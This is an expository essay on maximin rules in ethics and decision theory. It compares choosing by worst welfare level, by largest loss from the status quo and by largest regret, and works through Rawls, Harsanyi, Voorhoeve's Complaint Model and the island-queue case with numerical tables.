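# Maximin applied to losses from the status quo

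## What is the difference between the worst outcome and the worst loss?

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst result is least bad. The word is short for *maximum minimorum*, the greatest of the minima. Statisticians usually score results so that higher numbers are worse, and therefore call the rule minimax. Decision theorists apply it to choices under uncertainty, where the worst result is the one in the least favorable state of the world, while philosophers and economists apply a rule of the same form to questions of distribution, where the worst result is that of the worst-off person.

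Both uses of maximin require a measure of how bad a result is. It could be where a person ends up, or how much she loses from where she stands now. A rich man who loses half his fortune loses more than a poor woman who loses her last savings, but he is still rich and she has nothing. Her result is worse by the first measure and his is worse by the second, so a maximin rule will choose differently depending on which measure it uses.

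The statistician Abraham Wald gave the version for uncertainty its general form. In one example from *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald 1950), a buyer must accept or reject a lot of manufactured units, an unknown proportion of which are defective. Inspecting every unit costs too much, so the buyer decides from a sample. Any procedure for sampling and deciding has a "risk" at each possible proportion of defectives, which is the expected loss from a wrong final decision plus the cost of the observations. Wald's minimax solution is the procedure whose greatest risk, over all possible proportions, is smallest. It requires no estimate of how likely each proportion is. "Loss" here means the penalty for a wrong decision, regardless of how well off the buyer was before the lot arrived.

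The version for distribution is best known from the philosopher John Rawls. His difference principle, which he defended in *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls 1999, first published in 1971), holds that inequalities in income and wealth are just only if they work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. In *Two interpretations of the difference principle in Rawls's theory of justice*, Shenoy and Martin (1983) write this for a society of two classes as max{min{x₁, x₂}}, where each x is an index of the "primary goods", such as income, wealth and social position, that a typical member of the class can expect over a lifetime.

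Rawls was wary of calling the difference principle "maximin". In the book he kept that name for the rule of choice under uncertainty, since the difference principle is a principle of justice for a society's main institutions. He adopted the label a few years later, in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974), but insisted that the rule and the principle were very different things. The two are connected by Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose principles for their society without knowing which place in it they will occupy. For such a chooser, every social position is a possible state of the world, so the worst-off person's position is also the worst case. However, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Original Position*, Rawls later held that the choice rule alone cannot justify the difference principle. A rival principle that guarantees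 everyone an adequate minimum leaves the chooser with no intolerable result to guard against.

"Worst" can also range over people and states together. In *Rawls's difference principle and maximin rule of allocation*, Mongin and Pivato extend Rawls's criterion to cases where society does not know what each individual will receive. The ranking can then depend on whether the worst-off person is identified before or after the uncertainty is resolved. Suppose a coin toss gives 10 to one of two people and 0 to the other, while the alternative gives each a certain 4. Maximin favors the toss if it is applied to what each person expects beforehand, which is 5, but it favors the certain 4 if it is applied to the final amounts, because the toss leaves one person with 0.

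### Three rules and one example

Let wᵢ(a) be the welfare of person i under option a, a number measuring how well her life goes. Let sᵢ be her welfare in the status quo, the state of things just before anyone takes an option. Let bᵢ be her highest welfare under any available option. Three rules differ only in what they subtract from wᵢ(a).

- The level rule: choose the option a that maximises minᵢ wᵢ(a), the welfare of the worst-off person.
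- The loss rule: choose the option a that minimises maxᵢ (sᵢ − wᵢ(a)), the largest loss from the status quo.
- The regret rule: choose the option a that minimises maxᵢ (bᵢ − wᵢ(a)), the largest shortfall from the best available alternative.

The regret rule goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage's 1951 review of Wald's book. Savage's rule concerned a single decision-maker and compared each act's result in each state of the world with the best result any act would have yielded in that state. The formula above replaces states with people.

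Suppose three people have welfare levels of 90, 40 and 20. The status quo can no longer continue, and the only options are P, Q and R.

| | Best-off | Middle | Worst-off | Lowest level | Largest loss | Largest regret | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 90 | 40 | 20 | 20 | | | 150 |
| P | 60 | 38 | 18 | 18 | 30 | 28 | 116 |
| Q | 85 | 30 | 12 | 12 | 10 | 9 | 127 |
| R | 88 | 39 | 6 | 6 | 14 | 12 | 133 |

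The level rule selects P, which keeps the worst-off person at 18 but takes 30 points from the best-off. The loss rule selects Q, under which nobody loses more than 10 points. R has the largest total. The loss rule does not always favor the best-off person. It rejects P because the best-off person would lose too much, but it rejects R because the worst-off person would lose 14 points. Under Q, the largest loss falls on the person in the middle.

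The regret rule also selects Q here, and a line of algebra shows why:

sᵢ − wᵢ(a) = (sᵢ − bᵢ) + (bᵢ − wᵢ(a))

A person's loss is her unavoidable loss, which occurs whichever option the decision-maker takes, plus her regret. In the example, the best outcomes on offer are 88, 39 and 18, so the unavoidable losses are 2, 1 and 2. These are nearly equal, and the loss and regret rules rank the options alike. The rules can disagree when unavoidable losses are unequal. For example, if two people both stand at 50 and the options are (20, 40) and (25, 30), the largest losses are 30 and 25, so the loss rule selects the second option. But the first option leaves the first person only 5 below her best available outcome, while the second leaves the other person 10 below his, so the regret rule selects the first option.

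Unlike the other two rules, the regret rule can also change its choice between two options when a third is removed. Removing P from the table switches the choice from Q to R, even though the rule would not have selected P. The most the worst-off person can get falls from 18 to 12, which lowers R's largest regret from 12 to 6. The loss rule still ranks Q ahead of R, because removing an option does not change the status quo.

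### When everyone starts equal

Suppose that everyone has the same welfare c in the status quo. Then

maxᵢ (c − wᵢ(a)) = c − minᵢ wᵢ(a)

and whatever makes the largest loss smallest also makes the lowest level highest. The level rule and the loss rule become the same rule. If the three people in the table had all started at 50, with P, Q and R unchanged, the largest losses would be 32, 38 and 44, and the loss rule would select P.

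The loss rule and the level rule can disagree only if people start out unequal, and any inequality is enough. Suppose one option takes 2 points from a person well above the bottom, and another takes 1 point from the person at the bottom. The loss rule, which minimizes the largest loss, selects the second option. The level rule, which makes the worst-off person as well off as possible, selects the first, because the person who loses 2 points still ends up above the person at the bottom. The loss rule measures each person's claims from her present position, while the level rule gives that position no weight of its own. Whether it should have any is a moral question that the formulas don't settle.

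Writers on maximin often pass over the difference. *Minimizing Maximin* (Hubin 1980), a critique of Rawls's argument, describes the strategy as maximising one's minimum gain or, "what comes to the same thing", minimising one's maximum loss. Hubin then restates it as choosing the action with the best worst outcome. Going from gains to losses only changes the sign, since a gain of −7 is a loss of 7. Going from gains to outcomes requires every person, or every case, to have the same starting point. Hubin's example meets this condition because it has one chooser, whose starting fortune is the same in every possible circumstance. The equivalence between gains and outcomes fails when it is applied to several people who start in different places.

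Rawls's illustration in section 26 of *A Theory of Justice* shows how easily this can happen. His "gain-and-loss table" covers three decisions and three circumstances, with values in hundreds of dollars "in comparison with some initial situation".

| | c₁ | c₂ | c₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| d₁ | −7 | 8 | 12 |
| d₂ | −8 | 7 | 14 |
| d₃ | 5 | 6 | 8 |

(At least one copy of the revised edition has −5 in the bottom row, but Rawls says the worst d₃ can bring is a gain of five hundred dollars, and Hubin reprints the figure as 5.) Maximin selects d₃. Adding the chooser's initial fortune to every cell doesn't change this, so maximin selects d₃ whether the table shows her gains or her final holdings. If the columns instead represent three people who start with 30, 10 and 1, their final holdings are (23, 18, 13) under d₁, (22, 17, 15) under d₂ and (35, 16, 9) under d₃. Maximin on gains still selects d₃,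 but maximin on final holdings selects d₂ and ranks d₃ last.

When Rawls turns from this single chooser to society, he does speak of gains. The parties start from an equal division, so "those who benefit least have, so to speak, a veto", and people who have gained more must be able to justify their terms to those who have gained least. Elsewhere in the book he writes that how well off people would be under the initial equality plays no essential role, and that one simply maximises the expectations of the least favoured. The two passages are consistent because, when everyone starts equal, the person who gains least is also the person who ends lowest. Rawls chose that starting point deliberately. As Otsuka (2025) recounts in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, he contrasted equal division with a benchmark that counts advantages from each person's present situation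 in an unequal society. The loss rule uses this second benchmark, which Rawls rejected.

### Losses only, or gains as well

The formula for the loss rule contains an ambiguity that does not show in the table, where every option hurts everyone. If an option benefits person i, then sᵢ − wᵢ(a) is negative, and the formula treats her gain as a loss below zero. Minimising the largest such number then means maximising the smallest gain. This is the signed version of the rule, and it ranks options even when nobody loses. A stricter reading counts losses only, replacing every negative number with zero:

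minimise maxᵢ max(0, sᵢ − wᵢ(a))

The two versions rank options identically when every option leaves somebody worse off. They can differ when comparing options that leave nobody worse off. Suppose the status quo is (90, 40, 20), T yields (91, 41, 21), and U yields (90, 60, 40). The signed version selects T, because everyone gains 1 point under T and the best-off person gains nothing under U. This is an odd result for a rule whose appeal is that it spares people losses, since choosing T gives up 19 points for each of the two lower people so that the person at the top can gain 1. On the losses-only version, T and U tie at zero, and another consideration, such as the total or the position of the worst-off, has to decide between them.

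The versions also differ in how they treat the status quo when it is still available. The status quo scores zero on both. On the losses-only version, no option can score higher than zero, though any Pareto improvement (a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off) ties with the status quo. On the signed version, an option beats the status quo only if it makes everyone better off, so U only ties with it.

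The usual way to break such ties is leximin, which compares the second-worst positions when the worst are equally bad, then the third-worst, and so on. Rawls calls this the "lexical difference principle" and cites the economist Amartya Sen for it. Applied to changes in welfare, leximin ranks U above the status quo, because the smallest changes are equal and the next smallest is 20 under U and 0 under the status quo. Like maximin, leximin gives absolute priority to the worse position, however large the gains elsewhere. Hubin compares payoffs of (5, 6, 8) with payoffs of (5, 5, 36), and leximin selects the first because 1 extra unit in the second place outweighs 28 in the third.

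### What must be comparable between people

All three rules compare one person's number with another's, which is legitimate only if the numbers have a common meaning. The rules differ in how much common meaning they require.

The level rule requires knowing only who is worse off than whom. Rawls considers this an advantage of the difference principle, which needs no accurate comparison of how much different people benefit, as long as one can identify the least favoured person and work out what that person would rationally prefer. Squaring every welfare number in the P, Q, R table keeps everyone in the same order but stretches the gaps near the top. The lowest levels become 324 for P, 144 for Q and 36 for R, so the level rule still selects P. The largest losses become 4,500 for P, 875 for Q and 364 for R, so the loss rule switches from Q to R. Someone who knows only the order of welfare levels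 therefore cannot apply the loss rule, because it requires knowing whether a fall from 90 to 85 is larger or smaller than a fall from 20 to 12.

The loss rule gives the same answer even if each person's welfare scale has its own zero point, provided that one unit means the same for everybody. The level rule also needs a common zero point. If we add 100 to every number for the worst-off person, including the status quo, as if an observer had misjudged that person's welfare by a constant amount, no loss changes and the loss rule still selects Q. But the lowest welfare is now in the middle column, so the level rule switches from P to R. The regret rule and the rule of maximising total welfare don't need a common zero point either, so the loss rule is closer to utilitarianism than to Rawls in what a decision-maker has to know.

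Some principles of justice compare both how well off people are and how much they gain or lose. The Pigou-Dalton principle, which Adler (2013) defends in *The Pigou-Dalton Principle and the Structure of Distributive Justice*, favours moving welfare from a better-off person to a worse-off one when the recipient gains exactly what the giver loses and does not end up above the giver. Adler states separate conditions for the two comparisons, a "Level Condition" about who is better off and a "Delta Condition" about the sizes of the two changes, and neither follows from the other. An official may be sure that a homeless man is worse off than a shopkeeper without knowing which of them a new by-law would hurt more. She may also be confident that two people would suffer equally from losing a finger without knowing who is better off.

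### Harsanyi's objection

The best-known attack on maximin applies whether the rule is used on outcomes, losses or regrets. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, the economist John Harsanyi (1975) imagines a New Yorker with two job offers, a dull and badly paid one at home and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. The worst outcome of taking the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, so maximin rules it out, however unlikely a crash is. Death is also the largest loss from where the New Yorker stands now, and the largest regret. Harsanyi concluded that it is irrational to base conduct entirely on an unlikely misfortune, and he recommended maximising expected utility instead. Rawls had already granted that maximin is not in general a suitable guide under uncertainty. He reserved it for cases where the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little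 for gains above a guaranteed minimum and faces alternatives with results she could hardly accept.

Not all of Harsanyi's examples about distribution apply to every version of maximin. In one, a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two pneumonia patients, a man who is otherwise healthy and a man dying of cancer, who would gain a few months. Harsanyi takes the difference principle to favour the cancer patient, who is less fortunate. The regret rule favours the healthy man, who would forgo far more. But the complaint behind the example, that one position outweighs all the others together, does apply to every version. If one person loses 10 points under one option and a million other people lose 9 points each under another, the loss rule selects the second. Rawls himself raised a similar difficulty, that whether the better placed may gain a billion dollars could depend on a penny for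 the least favoured. Part of his answer was that the difference principle is not meant for such abstract possibilities. It governs the basic institutions of a society, where he thought such trade-offs would not come up. The loss rule cannot be defended this way, because it is meant for any choice that affects several people.

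## Should a person's loss count, or only how well off they end up?

Rawls could avoid awkward cases by applying the difference principle only to a society's basic institutions. A general account of right and wrong must also cover decisions about parks, medicines and airports. Leximin can have strange implications in those decisions, because even a trivial benefit to the worst-off person outweighs any benefit to someone slightly better off.

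The philosopher T. M. Scanlon wanted to avoid this result without becoming a utilitarian. *Contractualism and Utilitarianism* (1982) proposes that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for general agreement. Scanlon compared an arrangement A, which yields the highest average welfare but leaves a few people, the Losers, extremely badly off, with an alternative E, under which nobody would be nearly as badly off. The Losers have grounds for complaint against A, and the strength of their complaint depends on how badly off they are in absolute terms and how much better E would be for them, as well as on their being worst off. It weakens as their position under A improves, or as their gain under E shrinks relative to the sacrifices E requires from others. Scanlon compared "individual gains, losses and levels of welfare" one person against another,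 and did not add up small benefits across many people. He thought that even the proper limits of Rawls's difference principle depend on an informal comparison of this kind.

In his essay *Equality* (1979), Thomas Nagel weighed how much a person would gain against how well off that person is, using an example that Parfit quotes in *Equality or Priority?* (1995). Nagel imagines that he has two children, one healthy and happy, the other with a painful handicap. The family can move to a city, where the second child could get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the first child would flourish. The healthy child would gain substantially more from the suburb than the handicapped child would from the city. Nagel thought it more urgent to help the handicapped child, who is worse off, but he did not think this urgency was always decisive.

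A smaller case shows what leximin leaves out. Voorhoeve's *Should losses count?* (2006) describes a local council that can spend money either on improving a park where Bob walks his dog or on removing an old wall that blocks the ocean view from Ann's house. Ann and Bob are both moderately well off. Improving the park would benefit Bob modestly and not affect Ann, while removing the wall would greatly improve Ann's life and not affect Bob's.

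| Welfare | Improve the park | Remove the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 49 | 79 |
| Bob | 52 | 48 |

Leximin selects the park, because the lowest level is then 49 instead of 48. Ann forgoes 30 points so that Bob can have 4. A utilitarian would remove the wall, since the total is 127 with the wall gone and 101 with the better park. Ann would probably tell the council instead that she has far more at stake than Bob, and that Bob will be fine without the park. Leximin doesn't take this argument into account, because it compares the lowest level under each option, which is Ann's with the park and Bob's with the wall gone.

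### The Complaint Model

Philosophers generally credit Derek Parfit with turning Scanlon's remarks into a procedure, known as the Complaint Model. A complaint is a person's objection to an option because of what she would forgo under it. In a choice between two options, a person has a complaint only against the one that is worse for her. Her complaint is larger the more she would forgo and the lower her welfare would be under that option. The decision-maker compares the largest complaint against each option and chooses the option whose largest complaint is smaller.

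Scanlon left open how level and loss combine. Voorhoeve, who knew of no earlier attempt to make this exact, suggests replacing each person's welfare with its "moral value". An extra point of welfare always adds moral value, but it adds less the better off the person already is. If f converts welfare into moral value, and bᵢ is again the person's highest welfare under any available option, her complaint against option a is

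f(bᵢ) − f(wᵢ(a))

If f leaves welfare unchanged, the model is simply the regret rule. For illustration Voorhoeve lets f be the square root.

| | Moral value, park | Moral value, wall | Complaint against park | Complaint against wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 7 | 8.9 | 1.9 | 0 |
| Bob | 7.2 | 6.9 | 0 | 0.3 |

Ann's complaint against the park is 1.9 and Bob's complaint against removing the wall is 0.3, so the council should remove the wall. A utilitarian would give the same answer, but the model doesn't require adding anything up.

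The square root matters more when Bob is badly off. Suppose his welfare is 4 under one option and 0 under the other, while Ann still gets 49 or 79. Bob again has 4 points at stake and Ann has 30. But the square roots of 4 and 0 are 2 and 0, so Bob's complaint is 2, which is now stronger than Ann's 1.9. The difference is small, and the result depends heavily on the shape of the curve near zero. If Bob's two levels were 5 and 1, his complaint would fall to 1.2 and Ann's would be stronger. Anyone who seriously used the model would have to defend a particular curve, and Voorhoeve offers the square root only as an example.

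The "losses" in this model are shortfalls from the best available alternative, not from the status quo. Voorhoeve explicitly sets the status quo aside by assuming that every option departs from it and that nobody has a prior entitlement to anything. In the council's choice, Ann stands at 49 and Bob at 48 before the money is spent, and neither project makes either of them worse off. If only losses from the status quo counted, the park and the wall would tie at zero. Ann's complaint is about a view she has never had. So Scanlon's reason for looking beyond how well off people end up, that they care about what is at stake for them, supports counting forgone benefits, but it doesn't by itself support special protection for what people already have.

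### Choices that go in a circle

The economist Bertil Tungodden objected that the model violates transitivity, the principle that someone who chooses Y over X and Z over Y should also choose Z over X. *The Value of Equality* (Tungodden 2003) discusses transitivity among several other disputed features of egalitarian reasoning. Voorhoeve illustrates the objection with three distributions. The numbers below are already moral values, so no square roots are needed.

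| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 8 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Bob | 4 | 6.5 | 7 |
| Charlize | 4 | 5 | 7 |

In a choice between X and Y, Bob has a complaint of 2.5 against X and Ann has a complaint of 2 against Y, so the model selects Y. Between Y and Z, Charlize has a complaint of 2 against Y and Ann has one of 1.5 against Z, so it selects Z. Between X and Z, Bob and Charlize each have a complaint of 3 against X, but Ann's complaint against Z is 3.5, so it selects X. The choices form a cycle because Ann loses less than someone else gains in each move, from X to Y and from Y to Z, but loses more over both moves than anyone else gains. Tungodden concluded that people who accept transitivity should give up the model.

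Voorhoeve also rejects the model, but for a different reason. He adopts the philosopher John Broome's idea that two alternatives count as different if they differ in a way that is relevant to choosing between them. If losses matter morally, choosing X when Y was available is a different alternative from choosing X when Z was available, because people forgo different amounts. The three distributions therefore make six alternatives, each of which appears in only one of the three choices. Because the choices have no alternatives in common, the preferences among them can't violate transitivity. Insisting that X is the same alternative both times assumes that losses are irrelevant, which is the point in dispute.

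This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it also means that the model's consistency is no longer evidence in its favor, because no set of choices between pairs could violate transitivity once each alternative's description includes its rival. Voorhoeve concedes that it also makes decisions harder in practice, because a decision-maker cannot work through a long list by eliminating the worse of two options at a time. If we measure each complaint from the person's best result under all three distributions, the largest complaints are 3 against X, 2 against Y and 3.5 against Z, so Y wins. If X is removed, Z beats Y. Voorhoeve regards this as an inconvenience that we should accept if losses matter. We have to settle whether they do by looking at what the model recommends.

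### The queue on the island

His own objection is a case of that sort. Nine hundred young adults live evenly spaced along the coast of a circular island, named One to Nine Hundred in order. All have caught a disease that gets steadily worse and kills after 1,000 days. A treatment permanently halts the disease but does not reverse it, so each patient stays in the condition she is in when the treatment arrives. Sparing someone a day of decline has the same moral value at every stage. The whole supply of the treatment is at the center of the island. The coastal road runs one way, clockwise, and the drive from each patient to the next takes a day.

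Two roads, Alpha and Omega, lead to the coast. By Alpha, One waits 1 day, Two waits 2 days, and so on up to Nine Hundred, who waits 900. Omega reaches Nine Hundred after 2 days and then continues to One, Two and the rest, who each wait 2 days longer than they would by Alpha. Nine Hundred therefore has a complaint of 898 days against Alpha, while nobody has a complaint of more than 2 days against Omega, so the Complaint Model selects Omega.

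If we rank the patients by how long they wait, regardless of their names, every place in the queue is a day worse by Omega. The shortest wait is 1 day by Alpha and 2 by Omega, and the longest is 900 by Alpha and 901 by Omega. Nine Hundred moves from the back to the front, but Eight Hundred Ninety-Nine takes his place at the back and waits a day longer than Nine Hundred would have. A rule designed to give priority to those with the most to lose has therefore made every position worse, including the worst. Voorhoeve finds this unacceptable, and it is hard to disagree.

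Some obvious repairs don't help. The philosopher David Brink proposed that many complaints could together outweigh a larger one if each is close enough to it in size. But 2 days is not close to 898, so on this proposal Omega still wins. Another possibility is to add up all the complaints and minimize the sum. The complaints against Omega then come to 1,798 days, against 898 for Alpha, and Alpha wins. But the sum of complaints against an option is

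Σᵢ f(bᵢ) − Σᵢ f(wᵢ(a))

and the first term is the same for every option. Minimizing the sum of complaints is therefore the same as maximizing total moral value. This is prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more the worse off their recipients are, and it gets by without any information about losses. The Complaint Model was supposed to be an alternative to it.

A defender of losses might make the weaker claim that large losses deserve extra weight, but that the quality of each place in the queue matters too. Voorhoeve tests this claim with two more roads, Psi and Chi. Psi reaches Nine Hundred after one day and then continues to One and the others. Chi is like Psi, except that One has a form of the disease that progresses twice as fast after the first day, so his 2-day wait does as much damage as 3 days would do to anyone else.

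| Days of decline before treatment | Alpha | Omega | Psi | Chi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Two | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Eight Hundred Ninety-Nine | 899 | 901 | 900 | 900 |
| Nine Hundred | 900 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Alpha and Psi produce the same set of waits and differ only in who gets which. Nine Hundred can point out that he would wait 899 days longer under Alpha than under Psi, while each of the others would wait only one day longer under Psi than under Alpha, and that their extra days do not outweigh his even when added together. The reply is that nobody has yet joined the queue. It is sheer luck that Nine Hundred could be only first or last while everyone else could move by only one place, and such luck gives him no claim to be first. The people Voorhoeve discussed the case with divided roughly along these lines, and he was unsure himself.

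Voorhoeve thinks that Chi decides the question. Compared with Alpha, Chi makes the second place in the queue one day worse and improves no place. It would spare Nine Hundred 899 days, but give the others one or two extra days each, 900 in total. Voorhoeve judges that nobody has a claim to go to the front of a queue when this makes one place worse and none better. He reports that Parfit reached the same verdict about a similar case in a 2003 footnote, without further argument.

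The principle behind this judgment is Anonymous Pareto. It ranks one distribution above another if we could reassign the first distribution's welfare levels among the people so that nobody would be worse off than in the second and someone would be better off. Unlike ordinary Pareto, it doesn't require each particular person to be at least as well off, only each position from worst off to best off.

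According to Voorhoeve, anyone who prefers Psi to Alpha faces a dilemma. She can also prefer Chi to Alpha, which he finds counterintuitive, or she can prefer Alpha to Chi and explain why preventing a huge loss is decisive when the positions tie but does not matter when one of them differs by a day. It is not absurd for a consideration to act only as a tie-breaker, which is the role leximin gives the second-worst position. But someone moved by Nine Hundred's 899 days needs a reason why they should stop mattering, and saying that a preference for Chi would violate Anonymous Pareto only restates the verdict. She might do better to accept Chi, which is less outlandish than accepting Omega because only one place in the queue gets worse, and only by a day.

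Parfit had a further reason for doubting that the size of a person's loss matters in itself. In his 2016 talk *Improving Scanlon's Contractualism*, he compares two cases about Jack, who is 25. In Case One, without treatment, Jack will die at 30 and the other patients will live to 70. Doctors can either give Jack 40 more years or give each of the others 5 more. Parfit found it fairly plausible that they should treat Jack, even if there are twenty or more others. In Case Two, everyone will die at 30 without treatment, and doctors can either give Jack 40 more years or give Jack and all the others 5 more years each. Parfit thought the shared treatment was clearly better, even if it reached only seven others.

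Each person's potential loss is nearly the same in both cases. Jack would forgo 40 years of life in Case One and 35 in Case Two, and each of the others would forgo 5 in both. If we treat years of life as welfare, the square-root version of the Complaint Model favors Jack both times, by 2.9 to 0.3 and by 2.5 to 0.4. The main difference between the cases is how badly off the other patients are. Parfit concluded that Jack's claim in Case One is strong because he would die forty years before anyone else, and that Scanlon was wrong to rule out adding benefits across people. A view that counts only levels of welfare and numbers of people can explain both judgments.

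### What a person could have had

Voorhoeve credits the case for Nine Hundred to the philosopher Michael Otsuka, who later published a defense of its main premise. In *How it makes a moral difference that one is worse off*, Otsuka (2017) tries to isolate the comparison between what a person gets and what she herself could have got. Suppose you are deciding whether to bring one child into the world or none. In one version, the only possible child is Beth, who could live to 50 or to 70. In the other, you could have Beth, who would live to 50, or a different child, Ann, who would live to 70. The available lifespans are the same in both versions, so a principle based only on how well off people end up would not distinguish between them. Otsuka thinks the reason to choose the longer life is stronger when both lives would be Beth's, because Beth would then have a complaint about losing 20 years.

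Otsuka also describes a case in which he would override Anonymous Pareto. You are going to adopt twins who are not yet conceived, and one of them will be Beth whatever you do. Under the first option, Beth lives to 50 and her twin, Ann, lives to 71. Under the second, Beth lives to 70 and her twin, Cathy, lives to 50. The first option is better under Anonymous Pareto, which compares lifespans by position, because 71 and 50 is better than 70 and 50. Otsuka would still choose the second, because Beth gains 20 years, Cathy could not have lived longer, and Ann will never exist and so has no complaint.

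If Otsuka is right, Anonymous Pareto is not always decisive. But in his case Beth's gain makes nobody worse off, while putting Nine Hundred at the front makes 899 other people lose two days each and leaves one of them at the back. Voorhoeve had also restricted his argument to choices that affect the same, already existing people. Otsuka still wants to compare positions. When a person's existence depends on the choice, he gives her complaint some weight, but never enough to override what is better by position.

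Frances Kamm argued against Anonymous Pareto in *Morality, Mortality* (1993) with a case in which everyone already exists. As Voorhoeve tells it, Ann, Bob and Charlize are in a shipwreck. Ann and Bob have drifted apart and will drown without help, and rescuers have time to save only one of them. Charlize can swim ashore but will catch a nasty cold, unless the rescuers go to Bob, in which case they can pick her up on the way. Anonymous Pareto seems to require saving Bob, because one person dies either way and saving him also spares Charlize the cold. Kamm thinks this treats Ann unfairly. In her view, the rescuers should toss a coin, because a cold is too minor next to the loss of a life to decide who is saved.

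Voorhoeve replies that if an equal chance of rescue is itself a benefit, then tossing the coin is a third option, and the worst-off person does better under it than under a plan to save Bob, because even the person who drowns had a chance. Anonymous Pareto then doesn't favor saving Bob over tossing the coin. If a chance is not a benefit, he thinks the rescuers should save Bob and spare Charlize her cold. People who judge distributions only by final welfare will reject the first half of this reply, because it counts a chance as a good to someone who goes on to drown. For them, the coin leaves the worst-off position unchanged and adds a 50% chance that Charlize falls ill. They are left with the second half, which simply denies Kamm's intuition.

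More recent defenders of person-by-person comparison start from the separateness of persons, the idea that each of us has only one life and does not share in others' gains. *One-by-One* (Steuwer 2020) adapts an example from Nagel to illustrate this. If a single child must give up her friends and the countryside in return for a treatment, her parents need only ask whether the benefits to her outweigh the burdens. If one child gets the treatment and another gives up the friends and the countryside, that comparison no longer settles the matter, because the second child gets nothing in return.

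The same idea also constrains how we justify our actions. In *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, Steuwer (2021) argues that a justification must address a particular person, though not necessarily one we can name. He imagines a government that could avert a disaster by releasing a dust cloud over California that would kill the one resident with a certain genetic predisposition. The president can address that resident without knowing who it is, because the description already picks out one person before anyone acts. If a roulette wheel were to select the victim afterwards, "the Californian who is going to die" would not yet pick out anyone.

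Steuwer's subject is risk, but his argument also bears on the queue. The patient at the back is Nine Hundred under Alpha and Eight Hundred Ninety-Nine under Omega. Telling Nine Hundred that somebody has to be last doesn't explain why it should be him, when he could so easily have been first. Eight Hundred Ninety-Nine can be told that he would have waited 899 days anyway. Omega therefore looks less perverse when the patients are considered one at a time than when the queue is viewed as a whole. Its defenders still have to accept that every place in the queue gets worse, and Steuwer's concession on numbers seems unlikely to spare them that. He allows complaints to add up only when they are strong enough to be relevant to the complaint on the other side, and a complaint about two days hardly seems relevant to one about 898.

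### Losses from the status quo instead

The intransitivity objection does not apply to the loss rule. A person's loss from the status quo does not depend on the other options, so the rule can rank every option on a single scale. Suppose Ann, Bob and Charlize are now at 8, 7 and 7, and the largest loss to any of them is 3 under X, 2 under Y and 3.5 under Z. The loss rule ranks the options Y, X, Z, whether it compares two of them or all three. This holds as long as the status quo stays fixed, but the scale changes if a decision-maker acts on one choice and then measures losses for the next from people's new levels.

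The drawback of this stability is that the loss rule takes no account of what else could have happened to people. In Otsuka's example, a city needs a new airport, either to its southwest or to its southeast, and the arguments for the two sites are equally good. All the villagers are equally well off now. Those near the chosen site will suffer severely, while those near the other site will suffer moderately. Villagers due south, between the two sites, will suffer moderately either way. If the government builds in the southwest, the southern and southeastern villagers lose the same amount and end up equally well off. Yet Otsuka thinks the southeastern villagers have the weaker complaint, since they narrowly escaped something much worse. The loss rule doesn't capture this difference. Neither does the Complaint Model, which compares each person's outcome only with her best alternative and not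 with her worst.

The objection that levels matter is more serious for the plain loss rule, which gives them no weight, than for the Complaint Model, which gives them some through the curve f. Suppose Ann is at 79 and Bob is at 4, and either Ann must fall to 49 or Bob must fall to 0. Under the loss rule, Bob loses his last 4 points, because Ann would otherwise lose 30. If we applied the square root to losses from the status quo as well, Bob's loss would count as 2 and Ann's as about 1.9, as before, so Bob would be spared. But this result depends on the choice of curve just as much as it did in the Complaint Model.

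Parfit's cases raise a different problem, because nobody loses anything under any option if we measure from the lifespans people would have without treatment. A rule that counts only losses therefore doesn't favor any option in either case. The signed version of the rule, which also counts gains, selects the right option in Case Two, where the shared treatment gives everyone at least 5 more years. In Case One the options tie, because someone gains nothing either way. Breaking the tie by leximin on gains would give 5 extra years to people who would live to 70 anyway and let Jack die at 30.

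Minimizing the sum of everyone's losses is equivalent to utilitarianism if gains offset losses. The sum is then the total of everyone's starting levels minus total welfare under the option. Since the starting levels are fixed, minimizing the sum means maximizing total welfare. This equivalence does not hold if gains count as zero.

The island case is the most serious problem for the Complaint Model, but it is not a problem for the loss rule. On the day of the decision all 900 patients are equally healthy, so each loses as many days as she waits. The largest loss is 900 days on Alpha and 901 on Omega, so the loss rule selects Alpha. The Complaint Model goes wrong because it leaves out unavoidable losses. Eight Hundred Ninety-Nine will wait at least 899 days whichever road the driver takes, but the model counts only the 2 days that Omega adds. With leximin to break ties, the loss rule is also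 indifferent between Alpha and Psi and prefers Alpha to Chi, as Voorhoeve recommends.

This agreement holds only when everyone starts equal. When people start from unequal positions, the loss rule can also violate Anonymous Pareto. For example, it can reject a change because two people would trade places, even though every position improves. But Voorhoeve's defense of Anonymous Pareto does not automatically apply to such cases. He argued that nobody had a claim to any particular place because no queue had formed, and he assumed that nobody was entitled to anything. A person who would lose the place she already holds can dispute both premises, and a reply to her would have to show that holding the place gives her no claim to keep it.

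## Why measure losses from the present state of things?

Suppose a patient has a welfare of 60 today. It will fall to 20 if her doctor does nothing, but only to 45 if he treats her. The same treatment is a loss of 15 when measured from her welfare today and a gain of 25 when measured from what her welfare would be without it.

The loss rule uses the present state as its baseline. We could also measure losses from what would happen if nobody did anything, from what each person is entitled to, or from the best result each person could have had, which is the baseline of the regret rule.

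| Baseline | Her welfare at the baseline | If treated (45) | If untreated (20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present state | 60 | loses 15 | loses 40 |
| Doing nothing | 20 | gains 25 | no change |
| Entitlement, if she has a right to treatment | 45 | no change | loses 25 |
| Best alternative | 45 | no change | loses 25 |

The entitlement figure depends on the facts of the case. It might be 60 if the hospital had infected her through negligence and owed her full compensation, or 20 if nobody owed her anything.

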